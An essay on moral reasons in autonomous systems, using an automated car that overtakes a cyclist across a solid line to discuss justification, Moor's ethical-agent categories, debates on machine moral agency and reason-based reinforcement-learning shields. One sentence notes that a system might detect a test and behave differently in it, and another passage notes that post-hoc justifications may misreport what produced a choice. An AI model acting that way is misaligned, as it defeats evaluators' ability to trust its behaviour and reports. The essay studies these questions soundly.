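# Moral Reasons in Autonomous Systems: Giving Them, Scoring Them, and the Tracking and Tracing Conditions

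## What it means to give a moral reason for a choice

To give a moral reason for a choice is to support it with a fact that counts morally for or against an action, such as a risk of injury or a promise. People ask one another for such reasons, and they now ask machines too. An autonomous system is a machine that selects actions in its environment without a person approving each one, and some of those actions affect people's safety, time or rights. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such a system can act for a moral reason or can only produce a sentence that mentions one. They also need a way to tell good stated reasons from poor ones and to decide which people remain answerable for what the machine did.

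In what has become a standard test case, an automated car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, which the law forbids it to cross. The opposite lane is empty, so the car can either wait or cross the line and overtake with a wide gap. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented 18 specialists in automated driving with a version in which a passenger has a meeting to reach. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated the scene with a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit. They adapted it from a real case in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road and a human driver overtook. *CARE-Drive* (2026) reused the scene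 to test vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.

Unlike the trolley problems that dominated earlier writing on the ethics of automated cars, this example doesn't require anyone to die, but its stakes are still real. At the simulated speeds, each kilometre behind the cyclist takes twelve minutes instead of two, and the cyclist has a car close behind the whole time.

Suppose the car crosses, and somebody asks why. The system could return any of these:

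1. "At 11.5 seconds the driver's time-efficiency score fell below 0.7. The replanner started and selected an overtaking path."
2. "To get the passenger to the office on time."
3. "Following this closely was making the cyclist uneasy and the passenger late. The line is there to keep cars out of the way of oncoming traffic, and the opposite lane was clear for the whole distance the manoeuvre needed. A wide gap kept the cyclist safe. So the rule gives way here. With a car approaching, or without room for the gap, it would not have."

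The log entry is close to a real one. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a simulated car that follows a cyclist for 11 seconds, crosses that 0.7 threshold at 11.5, replans, overtakes and reaches its goal in 18 seconds. An engineer looking for a fault would want exactly this kind of answer. A cyclist who wants to know whether the car *should* have overtaken gets nothing from it. The phrase "driver's score" gives the entry an ethical flavour, but nothing in it shows why the threshold is 0.7 rather than 0.5, or why an impatient driver should prevail over a traffic rule. (In the simulation, the overtaking manoeuvre also pushed down the score that stood for the policymaker's concern with the rule.)

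The goal statement is better because it at least names something worth having, but a getaway driver could give an answer of the same form. The statement leaves out the downsides of the crossing and who bore the risk.

Only the long answer is a moral justification, because it tries to show that the moral considerations, weighed together, permit or require the action. It names the cyclist's safety, the passenger's time and the traffic rule, and it gives a reason for setting the rule aside. The justification could still be a bad one. For example, the line may also protect people turning out of a hidden driveway, which would make the empty lane a weaker reason than it seems. But a critic can raise that objection to the long answer, whereas the log entry contains no moral reasoning to dispute.

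### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out the terms philosophers of action use for these differences. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration that an agent acted on. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the action happened, and it need not favour the action or have guided anyone.

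The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so her infidelity can't be a normative reason for anything. Even if it were real, it would hardly justify murder. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but the reason that explains the killing is that he *believes* she has been unfaithful.

In the car's case, all three can involve the cyclist's unease. The cyclist is uneasy with a vehicle close behind, which counts in favour of overtaking. If the planning software selects the overtaking path in response to that unease, the unease is also the car's motivating reason, assuming for now that a car can have one. The explanation of the manoeuvre will include the fact that an internal measure of the cyclist's comfort had dropped.

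The reasons that favour, guide and explain a car's action can differ just as easily. Suppose the sensors miss an approaching motorcycle and the software treats the lane as clear. Like Othello, the car acts on something that is not true, and the explanation is that its perception software registered a clear lane. Or suppose the manufacturer set the wide gap to save money on scratched bodywork. Protecting the cyclist is a good reason to leave the gap, but it is not why the manufacturer chose it. The encyclopedia gives a similar human example, in which a corrupt finance minister introduces a sugar tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may well reduce child obesity, but she does not introduce it for that reason. Some explanations neither favour an action nor guide whoever performs it. If a software update moved the threshold overnight, that may explain why the car overtook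 on Tuesday after waiting on Monday, but it is not a reason to overtake on either day.

In a harder case from the encyclopedia, someone runs into a burning house because a child is trapped there, but cares only about the praise and reward that will follow. This person acts on the right fact but still lacks something. Some philosophers think it is the right kind of concern for the child, while others think it is a grasp of the fact *as* a moral reason. A car whose planner gives cyclists room because collisions are expensive looks much like this rescuer.

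It is tempting to think that a sufficiently detailed log would close the distance between explaining and justifying. An older dispute about human action suggests otherwise. Donald Davidson held in 1963 that an agent's reason is a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. Most philosophers have since given that up, partly because it misdescribes deliberation: Othello thinks about what Desdemona has done, and hardly at all about what he believes. Motivating reasons are mostly about the world. The log entry is about the car's internal states, and adding more internal states makes it a fuller explanation without making it a justification. (It might still be very good evidence about *which* facts on the road affected the choice.)

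Philosophers dispute whether facts that nobody could have known bear on what a person ought to do. Judith Thomson imagined a person whose light switch, through a freak coincidence, will burn a neighbour badly if it is flipped. Given all the facts, the person ought to leave the switch alone, but given what anyone could know, flipping it seems fine. For a car that crosses the line towards a vehicle its sensors could not have detected, it seems best to keep both verdicts. Engineers need to know what the car should have done given everything that was there, while blame depends much more on the information available to the car or its designers.

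Specialists mix explanation with justification too. Suryana and colleagues define "reasons" as normative reasons, and their study applies a theory of meaningful human control, which holds that automated systems should respond to the reasons of the people concerned. Yet when they asked experts about the cyclist, they asked for a prediction of what would happen next and why. Some experts answered that the car would stay behind because its makers program it to obey traffic law, which explains the waiting but doesn't justify it. Others went beyond the question and said what the car *should* do. Several of them argued that it should overtake, and only one, the only expert with a background in the legal side of automated driving, argued that it should stay behind. These answers can't be treated as a vote, since they came only from people who volunteered them, but they do show that a good explanation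 of a car's behaviour can be far from an endorsement of it.

### Why a list of reasons does not settle the matter

Most reasons are what philosophers call *pro tanto*, meaning that each counts for something but doesn't settle the question alone. You have a reason to tell a joke if it's funny, and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. For the car, *CARE-Drive* describes the conflict as a trade-off among legality, efficiency and comfort. Overtaking would save time and spare the cyclist a car behind them, while waiting would obey the line marking. These reasons can all hold at once, and someone could know them all and still not know what the car ought to do.

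Headings such as "safety" can mislead because they only classify the particular facts that are the reasons. In the interviews, one expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, because overtaking is risky. Another cited safety as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts the traffic around it. So "safety" is a poor answer to "why did you cross?" unless someone adds whose safety is at stake and what threatens it.

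A consideration can also fail to decide a choice in more than one way. The rule against crossing might apply but be outweighed by other considerations, or it might not apply. One of the experts said that in the UK a driver may legally pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, and the simulated cyclist travels at 5 km/h, or about 3 mph. If the expert is right about the law, there would be no legal objection to crossing on a British road. Whether the rule is outweighed or doesn't apply affects how the car should drive, because an outweighed rule plausibly still constrains the car, for example by requiring it to cross as briefly as possible.

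The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways in which reasons can fail to behave like weights on a scale. Reasons do not always add up. The passenger's lateness, the driver's impatience and the slowness of the trip may be one delay counted three times rather than three separate reasons to cross the line. Some reasons also seem to deprive competing reasons of their force or exclude them from consideration. One might hold that a solid line works this way, because its purpose is to stop drivers from reconsidering whether to cross each time they are in a hurry. On that view, weighing the line against a passenger's lost minutes already misunderstands it. The interviewed experts disagreed on a similar question. Several treated obedience to traffic law as a moral baseline, while one thought a car should depart from the posted speed limit where keeping to it would increase the risk.

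Sometimes neither side defeats the other when the reasons are weighed, and the agent may then choose either option. A justification for crossing can therefore succeed by showing that crossing was permissible, without showing that waiting would have been wrong. It must still compare the two sides and explain why the losing considerations lost, and ideally what would have made them win.

### Ethical by design, or by representing ethics

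In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by how ethics enters into them. An *ethical impact agent* merely has effects that matter morally; his example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about a situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* does the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

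For the car, the most important distinction is between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A car that can never cross a solid line may be quite safe, and its designers may have built it that way solely to protect oncoming drivers. But the software contains only the prohibition, not the reason for it. An explicit ethical agent would have to represent the danger to oncoming drivers as a reason against crossing and weigh it against the reasons in favour. Moor describes such a machine as acting *from* ethics, whereas an implicit agent acts only according to it.

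The simulated car with driver, cyclist and policymaker scores is harder to classify than it looks. It compares quantities that stand for different people's concerns, but it would drive the same path if someone renamed the scores A, B and C, so the labels alone can't make the system explicit.

Even a system that clearly qualifies as giving moral reasons can reach a terrible answer. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a smart-home program that applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology on which, among other conditions, a bad effect must never be the means to a good one. In the test scenario, there was a fire at night and people needed light to find their way out. Having the lights on had a value of −1, because it used electricity, and people being safe had a value of +10. The lights were therefore a bad effect serving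 as the means to a good one, so the program classified the plan as impermissible and the house was not evacuated. The researchers had not foreseen this and at first could not agree on how to fix it. The model explicitly represented every moral consideration, and the values plainly favoured getting people out.

Moor thought we could test a machine's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. He argued that people disagree too much about the right verdicts for matching human verdicts to be a convincing test. If a machine's justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would be evidence of competence in that area. Moor seems right about verdicts, but his test assumes that the same process produces both the decision and the justification. A manufacturer could easily build a car that makes decisions with one process and justifies them with another.

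### Three questions to keep apart

If the car's planner reacted only to the 0.7 threshold and the manufacturer added a language model to write an explanation afterwards, the model might produce the long justification above, word for word. The moral reasoning would be exactly as good as before, but we would learn nothing from it about why the car crossed.

Whether a system can act for a reason is a question about the process that makes the choice, including whether that process is reason-responsive, meaning that it tends to choose differently when the relevant reasons differ. A car without language might meet this standard.

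One can assess the quality of a stated justification as one would assess a student's essay, by asking whether it finds the considerations that matter and weighs them sensibly. Judging its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what produced the choice, requires separate evidence.

Even an excellent justification from the car does not settle which human answers for the choice either. Dennis and Fisher place the onus for an explicitly ethical system on its developer or deployer, arguing that the system is not a full moral agent. In the cyclist case, the candidates also include the person in the driver's seat. Several of the interviewed experts expected that person to lose patience, take the wheel and cross the line themselves, in which case a human could answer the question "why did you cross?"

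## Whether a machine can act for a moral reason

A considerate driver may cross the solid line because the cyclist ahead is uneasy. An automated car can make the same manoeuvre with the same timing and gap, but philosophers disagree about whether the cyclist's unease could ever be the car's reason for making it. Much of the argument began with autonomous weapons. "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, makes two independent objections to such weapons. The first is that machines cannot make moral judgements, because nobody can codify morality. The second is that even if a machine always chose correctly, it would not act for the right reasons, and that this is a moral defect in itself.

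### Rules, examples and judgement

According to the objection about codes, a machine makes moral choices by applying rules that somebody has written into it, and no set of rules gets every case right when applied without moral understanding. The conclusion is that a machine will sometimes choose wrongly where a person of good judgement would not.

The premise about rules has wide support. Mill, a utilitarian, thought that hardly any rule of conduct could do without exceptions, and modern defenders of rule-based ethics usually allow that applying a rule takes sensitivity and imagination. The smart-home program was following its rule correctly when it left people in a burning house. Similarly, the overtaking rule "Cross only if the lane is clear and the cyclist is doing less than 10 km/h" would let a car pass a cyclist who is slow because she is about to turn across the road, or because she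 is seven years old and wobbling. A programmer could add clauses for these cases, but they would contain words like "wobbling" and "about to", and something would have to judge when those apply.

The problem is the premise about machines. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) answers that if morality resists codification, this is a problem with one way of programming machines. A car that learns from examples runs on code, but that code multiplies and adds numbers and contains no rule for when a driver may cross a line on the road. If the whole trained network counts as one enormous rule, as a sceptic might insist, then whatever goes on in a human brain may count as one too, and it becomes much less plausible that no rule could get moral cases right.

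Joris Graff, in a 2024 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, is sceptical even about machines that learn. Graff's argument rests on moral sensitivity, a trained skill of seeing which features of a situation matter morally and how. People acquire it by growing up among others who share their concerns and correct them. A machine learns from examples without that upbringing, so it may generalise from them in ways that no person would. A car trained on thousands of good overtakes might learn to leave a wide gap around bicycles, but still pass too close to a woman who has got off and is pushing hers.

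This is plausible as a prediction. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, say that current language models can identify the morally relevant features of new cases. But they also cite Kilov and colleagues (2025), who found that the models' moral reasoning was at human level or better where those features were clear, and below it where they were not. Noticing what matters is the skill Graff has in mind. The argument is weaker as a proof that no machine could *ever* act for a moral reason, because sensitivity comes in degrees and people miss things too. Many drivers who grew up among other people still pass too close to cyclists. Graff also leaves room for machines in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less. Overtaking may be a borderline case, since the relevant facts are few and mostly visible, though the interviewed experts still disagreed about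 what to do with them.

### The soldier who fights justly out of hatred

Suppose the car never errs. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant this for the sake of argument, and their other objection then goes roughly as follows:

1. To act for a reason, an agent needs certain attitudes: a belief and a desire, or at least the attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the act.
2. Machines have no such attitudes.
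3. So a machine never acts for a moral reason, however good its choices are.
4. There is something wrong with giving decisions about life and death to an agent that cannot act for moral reasons.

To support the claim that this is wrong, they describe a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. An army drawn mostly from that group invades his country, so he enlists. He kills only enemy combatants and follows the rules of war, but he does it all out of hatred. Most people feel that something is badly wrong here, even though a better man in his place would have killed the same people.

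The soldier is troubling for three reasons. He is full of hatred, he has no regard for the people he kills, and nobody would trust him to follow the rules of war if they conflicted with his hatred. A machine with no motives has no hatred, and the argument assumes that it always chooses correctly, so it isn't unreliable either. It shares only the soldier's lack of regard, and it isn't clear that this would trouble us much without the other two.

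Purves, Jenkins and Strawser saw the difficulty and added the example of a sociopathic soldier, who hates nobody and is unmoved by moral considerations. He is closer to the machine, but he is still a person with motives, perhaps pay or excitement, and he falls short of a standard that people apply to one another. A machine falls short of that standard only if it is the kind of thing the standard applies to.

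Their view has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. They concede that a mine with sensors that spared civilians would face a moral objection that the ordinary mine does not, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that other considerations can outweigh the objection, and that sparing civilians is an improvement. The position is consistent, but anyone who sees nothing to regret in the new sensors has grounds to doubt that acting without moral reasons is a defect in a machine.

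*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument as incoherent because it assumes that a machine can make genuine decisions but bear no responsibility for them. If the machine really decides, it is an agent and may have reasons. If it doesn't, the decisions belong to the people who built and deployed it, whose reasons we can ask about. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also judges the argument unsound. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers who made the argument, later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Skerker. There they acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

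The car's lack of regard looks even less like a defect on the rural road, because the objection concerns choices about life and death, and overtaking a cyclist with a wide gap barely qualifies. If a human driver left that gap only to protect his paintwork, we would think less of him, although the cyclist would be just as safe. If the car has no motives, we can't fault it in the same way, though we could perhaps fault its manufacturer.

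### Whether reasons need feelings

The claim that machines lack the necessary attitudes still needs a defence, and the usual one appeals to consciousness. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding both require it, so an artificial agent without consciousness cannot be a moral agent. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, develops the thought through an imaginary creature. A moral zombie gives to charity, betrays people and protects the vulnerable just as humans do, but there is nothing it is like to be one. It never feels pain, guilt or sympathy. Véliz regards algorithms as partial, real-life versions of this creature, and her argument comes down to this:

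1. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
2. Only a being that values something can act for moral reasons.
3. Algorithms do not feel.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove it of rocks, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms do feel. Her case for tying moral reasons to feeling relies heavily on pain. She argues that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. Without that experience, a machine's "values" are items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. This describes the simulated car rather well. It holds a comfort score for the cyclist, but the score doesn't distinguish a frightened cyclist from a cold one. She therefore denies that anything could be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense without being conscious.

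Semler replies that the attitudes behind action mostly don't feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of that belief, with no accompanying experience. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. People also constantly reason about other people's pain without feeling it. A being that had never felt pain could know that sufferers want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the being to know its obligations.

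Suppose a driver who has never ridden a bicycle has read that cyclists feel uneasy when a car follows close behind, and so he drops back. It would be strange to deny that the cyclist's unease is his reason. A defender of Véliz can answer that this driver has been afraid of something before and only has to extend the feeling to a new case, whereas an autonomous car has no feeling to extend. That seems to be the sceptic's best reply, but the sceptic must then explain what the feeling contributes beyond helping the driver notice the unease and moving him to act on it. If a machine could notice the unease and act on it without feeling, Semler would say that feeling is just how humans usually do so.

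Psychopaths look like a human test case because they can often work out what other people feel without sharing the feeling. Some philosophers take their conduct as evidence that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, who understand moral concepts but ignore them or lack the motivation to follow them. Both readings fit the behaviour, so the example does little to settle whether moral agency requires shared feeling.

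Language models have weakened Véliz's supporting claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and that one can only programme it differently. If a passenger tells a language model that the hedge ahead hides a driveway, the model may well withdraw its advice to overtake. Designers have practical reasons to want more of this responsiveness. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes err, and so should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. Véliz could reply that the passenger has merely supplied a new input and received a new output. That may be right, but the reply assumes that responding to a reason involves more than this, which is the point in dispute.

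### Recognising a reason by what the recognition does

Functionalists define a mental state by its role among an agent's inputs, other states and behaviour. On this view, a machine recognises a reason if one of its states plays the role that recognising a reason plays in a person. Semler says this role requires the agent to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against its options, and choose differently when those features differ. She imagines a man with a quick route home, on which he would injure a bystander, and a slower one on which he would injure nobody. He recognises the moral reason only if he notices the bystander, takes the injury as counting against the quick route, and lets that guide where he goes.

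A car with these capacities would register the cyclist's unease, count it against staying close, and wait if the cyclist signalled that she was turning off in fifty metres. The simulated car, with its scores and its threshold, manages only part of this. (Some designers build software that represents reasons explicitly and computes the choice from them, which at least gives one somewhere to look.)

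Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a functional reading of what John Rawls called acting *from* a principle. Rawls contrasted citizens who are committed to principles of justice with citizens who comply only while it suits them. On this reading, the opportunists fall short because their compliance is fragile, not because of how they feel. People act from a principle when they would keep to it across the circumstances they might meet, including those in which breaking it would benefit them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that any current system has this capacity, but they see no reason why a system would need sentience to have it.

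For the car this would mean leaving the gap even when the passenger is late, no camera is watching and a scrape would cost the manufacturer nothing. Engineers can run such trials repeatedly, which nobody can do with a human driver, though a sophisticated system might detect the trial and behave differently in it. Robustness alone is not enough, however. A car with a fixed ban on crossing solid lines would obey it more steadily than any human, but it would also stay stuck behind a fallen tree until someone removed it. Evidence that a machine acts from a reason has to show both that its behavior stays steady when doing right merely becomes less advantageous and that its behavior changes when the reasons themselves change.

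*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a test for whether an artificial agent helps for a moral reason. The experiment varied how much a tall simulated agent lost by helping a short one. An agent that keeps helping as its losses grow looks committed, but it may only be inflexible. Experimenters must therefore also increase the losses from some morally neutral behaviour and see whether the agent stops. The experiment covered only helping, so the paper draws no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition.

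*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) sets a lower standard, requiring only that people be able to explain a machine's behaviour by reasons the machine can give for it. Read loosely, this standard is too weak, because even a car whose explanations come from a separate language model would meet it.

None of these tests will persuade Véliz, because her moral zombie acts exactly as a person would. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer with Kant's point that people cannot be certain even of their own motives, and argue that it is unfair to demand proof from a machine that no human could supply. That is a good reply to someone who asks how we could ever tell whether a machine acted for a moral reason, but it is weaker against Véliz, because we can be quite unsure whether a neighbour acted out of kindness and still be sure that she is capable of it.

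### Companies, which feel nothing

Many philosophers already accept that some agents without consciousness act for reasons. Suppose a bus company receives complaints from cyclists, debates them and orders its drivers to leave more room. We would naturally say the company did this because its buses were frightening people, even though the company has no experiences. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that groups like this can be agents, give three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to understand and judge what is at stake, and control what it chooses. The conditions do not include feeling. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies them to AI and warns that a system can represent complicated moral judgements without controlling the things it judges. A language model that only writes the car's explanations would fail for that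 reason, while the planner would at least have control.

But companies are made up of people, and somebody at the bus company could imagine what it is like to have a bus go past at arm's length. Semler acknowledges that opponents can attribute a group's agency to the consciousness of its members, and she does not rest her own case on groups. If a car got its reasons from its designers as a company gets them from its staff, the agent acting for the cyclist's sake might well be the manufacturer, with the car as its instrument. The comparison shows that an agent need not be conscious itself, but it can't show that an agent could act for moral reasons if no conscious being were involved.

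### The option of acting immorally

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, leaves consciousness aside and asks what a machine would need to deserve moral praise. The machine must follow moral rules because it endorses them, meaning that it accepts them as valid in their own right, and not because it fears punishment or because someone hardwired the behaviour. Endorsement requires the ability to reflect on one's own beliefs and motives and to decide whether they are good reasons for acting. An agent with this ability may also decide that a moral rule is not a good enough reason, so a machine that could earn praise could also deliberately do wrong.

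The main worry here is less that a reflective machine might be tempted to break its moral rules than that it might discover gaps and contradictions in them and stop treating them as binding. Suppose a self-driving car works out that it cannot both obey the lane marking and keep a safe distance from a cyclist. It might sensibly conclude that it may cross the line in this case. It might also conclude that such badly drafted rules don't bind it anywhere, even at school crossings, and no regulator would license a car that reasoned this way. Podschwadek classes existing self-driving cars as mere carriers of information, unable to reflect on their programming and decide to act differently for good reasons, so they earn no praise even when they pass a cyclist gently.

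Podschwadek's account is in tension with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's hope that designers could make a machine's commitment to its principles more durable than a human's. Protecting a machine against weakness of will seems harmless to its autonomy, but on Podschwadek's account, a machine that could never reconsider a rule would deserve no praise for obeying it.

Acting for a moral reason may require less than deserving praise does, though. Some people are so decent that they could not bring themselves to run a cyclist off the road, but they still slow down for the cyclist's sake. They can consider running the cyclist off the road and see why it would be wrong. A machine that could do the same, with no real possibility of choosing wrongly, might act for moral reasons without deserving praise.

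### The premises that carry the disagreement

Most of the dispute depends on Véliz's premise that only a being that feels can value anything. Someone who accepts it can deny that a car acts for the sake of cyclists even if it has treated them impeccably for years, while someone who rejects it needs only to find states in the car that play the right functional role. The codifiability objection matters far less, because it applies only to machines that run on written moral rules. The example of the hateful soldier matters only to someone who already believes that the machine has no moral reasons. Both sides can probably agree that something as simple as the simulated car doesn't act for moral reasons, since even on Semler's account a score that crosses a threshold hardly amounts to recognising a reason.

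A sceptic can still accept the reasons given by a machine that only states them, because whether the cyclist was uneasy, and whether that counts in favour of overtaking, doesn't depend on who points it out. A printed highway code has no concern for anyone, but a learner can still find out from it why roads have solid lines. So the sceptic can agree that the car's justification is sound, that it includes something a tired driver had missed, and that the driver ought to act on it. But the sceptic won't praise or blame the car, and will treat "I overtook because the cyclist was uneasy" as a claim about the road that may well be true, rather than as a report of the car's motive.

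## Systems that derive their choices from explicit reasons

A language model that explains a finished planner's choices may cite reasons that had no effect on them. Engineers can instead build a car that has to work out which reasons apply, and which of them prevail, before it can select a manoeuvre. Its justification is then a record of that reasoning. This doesn't settle the dispute over whether such a car would act *for* those reasons, in the sense that Véliz denies to anything without feeling.

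The main design of this kind comes from a group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) sets out the formal scheme and leaves the testing for later. Dargasz then built and tested a first version in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

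### A learner, a filter and a judge

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to a higher total. A delivery robot trained this way will find the fastest route even if a pedestrian is standing on it, unless the reward accounts for the pedestrian. A common remedy is to penalize harm, say with a reward of −1 for knocking somebody over. Baum and colleagues object that this treats the moral quality of an action as a quantity and leaves the robot's conduct without an explicit justification.

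They leave the delivery reward alone and put a moral filter around the learner. Their example is a small grid world with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. A robot has to carry a package across. People wander about, and some fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into somebody on the bridge, that person falls in too. At every time step the process runs as follows:

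1. The program receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as that somebody is on the bridge or that somebody is drowning.
2. A reasoning module finds the stored rules that these facts set off. Each rule links a fact to a type of action, for example "if somebody is drowning, rescue them".
3. The module checks whether any single next step would fit all of these rules. If none would, a ranking of the rules decides which prevail.
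4. A shield, which is a component that blocks forbidden actions, removes every next step that doesn't fit the prevailing rules.
5. The learner takes whichever of the remaining steps best serves the delivery.
6. A moral judge, either a person or another program, looks at what the robot did. If it was wrong, the judge reports what the robot ought to have done and which fact was the reason.

Dargasz's version uses a shield for some duties and a separately trained network for others. The duty not to push people leaves the robot many possible moves, so a shield is enough. The learner ranks its options by preference, and the shield lets the first acceptable one through. Rescuing somebody is a task, and a robot that merely avoided forbidden moves might never reach the water, so the separate network controls the robot until the person is out. For the car, a shield could enforce the duty to stay behind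 the line while the planner chose the speed and following distance. Overtaking would be a task like the rescue and would call for a separate network.

### Reasons as prioritised defaults

The reasoning module uses a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, who treats a reason as the premise of a *default*, a rule that holds unless something defeats it. "If the centre line is solid, stay in lane" is a default. Unlike a strict rule, a default can have exceptions without being false, so it still counts in later cases.

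Horty's reasoner has a set of facts, a set of defaults and a ranking of those defaults, which may leave some pairs unranked. To work out what it ought to do, the reasoner looks for a set of defaults that it can accept together. Baum and colleagues restate the tests that he applies:

- A default is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults accepted so far.
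- It is *conflicted* if those same facts and conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered default of higher rank has a conclusion that contradicts its own, given the facts.

A default is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The reasoner may accept a set of defaults when the set contains exactly those that are binding relative to it, so that after accepting the set, the reasoner would have no default to add or drop.

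### The cyclist with three defaults

Suppose the car behind the cyclist has these defaults:

1. *Line*: if the centre line is solid, stay in lane.
2. *Unease*: if following is making the cyclist uneasy, overtake.
3. *Oncoming*: if a vehicle is approaching in the opposite lane, stay in lane.

The line is solid, the cyclist is uneasy and the opposite lane is empty. The module also includes the constraint that the car can't stay in lane and overtake at once. Suppose first that the manufacturer has ranked Unease below the other two reasons. Line and Unease are both triggered, but they contradict each other and Line ranks higher, so Line defeats Unease and the only acceptable set contains Line alone. The shield removes every steering command that would take the car over the line, so the car waits. Its justification would be: "I stayed in lane because the line is solid. The cyclist's unease favoured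 overtaking, but the line has priority."

The manufacturer now moves Unease above Line, leaving Oncoming at the top. The same facts trigger the same defaults, but Unease now defeats Line and the car overtakes: "I overtook because following was making the cyclist uneasy. The solid line favoured staying in lane, but the cyclist's unease has priority." The module can also compute what would have changed the choice. An approaching vehicle would have triggered Oncoming, which would have defeated Unease, and the car would have waited.

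This explanation is much closer to a moral justification than a log entry about a threshold of 0.7. It includes the consideration that prevailed, the one that was overridden, and a circumstance that would have reversed their order. It doesn't explain why the cyclist's unease should have priority over the line. A person might say that the line protects oncoming traffic and that there wasn't any, but the module has only the ranking. The passenger's meeting is also missing, because in this design arriving on time is the learner's own goal and part of the reward, and every moral duty overrides it.

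The definitions also have an odd consequence when a vehicle is approaching. The car correctly waits, but it has only one reason to do so, the vehicle, when one would expect the line to be a second. Unease is still triggered and still outranks Line, so it defeats Line even though Oncoming defeats Unease.

If the manufacturer never ranks Line against Unease, there are two acceptable sets, one for waiting and one for overtaking. Baum and colleagues let the program pick one at random so that it doesn't get stuck. Two identical cars might then do different things on the same road, each with a justification. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the architecture, which passes both options to the component that pursues the system's ordinary goals. In the paper's example, a patient tells an automated therapist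 that he is going to hurt himself in the park and asks it not to intervene. The moral module permits either reporting the danger or respecting the wish, and the decision-making component chooses, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is. That is surely better than choosing at random, but the reasons then justify only the set of permitted options, and the basis for the final choice may be hidden in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

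### Learning from a judge's corrections

In Baum and colleagues' scheme, the program starts with no reasons, so the first time somebody falls into the water, the robot carries on with its delivery. If the judge objects that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning, the module adds that reason as a rule, unless it already has it, and ranks the rule above every default it had been acting on. The robot then prioritizes the rescue when the same facts come up again.

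Jahn and colleagues show how this could fill a gap in the therapy case. Their imaginary system starts with one default for protecting sensitive data and another for following the patient's wishes. When the patient announces his plan, his location counts as sensitive, so the system keeps it private and takes no action. The human adviser says it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable, and the system gains a new default that outranks the one for privacy.

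People criticise one another in much this way, without first writing down a complete moral code. Baum and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Neufeld and others, who filtered a learner's actions through a rule set fixed in advance. A car that has no ranking between the line and the cyclist's unease could learn one from a single complaint: "You should have overtaken, because the cyclist was uneasy."

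That complaint contains too little information. The judge may have been thinking of a straight, empty road, but the module learns that unease outranks the line wherever the two conflict. At a blind bend no approaching vehicle is visible, so Oncoming isn't triggered, and the car pulls out. The module would learn about blind bends from the judge's next complaint, after a mistake that does no harm in a simulator.

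The published procedure also handles changes of mind badly, because it adds rankings and never removes any. If a judge ranks the line above unease and later reverses the verdict, the module ranks each above the other. Under a literal reading of Horty's definitions, each default then defeats the other, so neither binds, and the planner may do whatever gets the passenger there fastest. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future research. For their first tests, they planned to use a programmed judge that could not contradict itself.

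### What the robot did on the bridge

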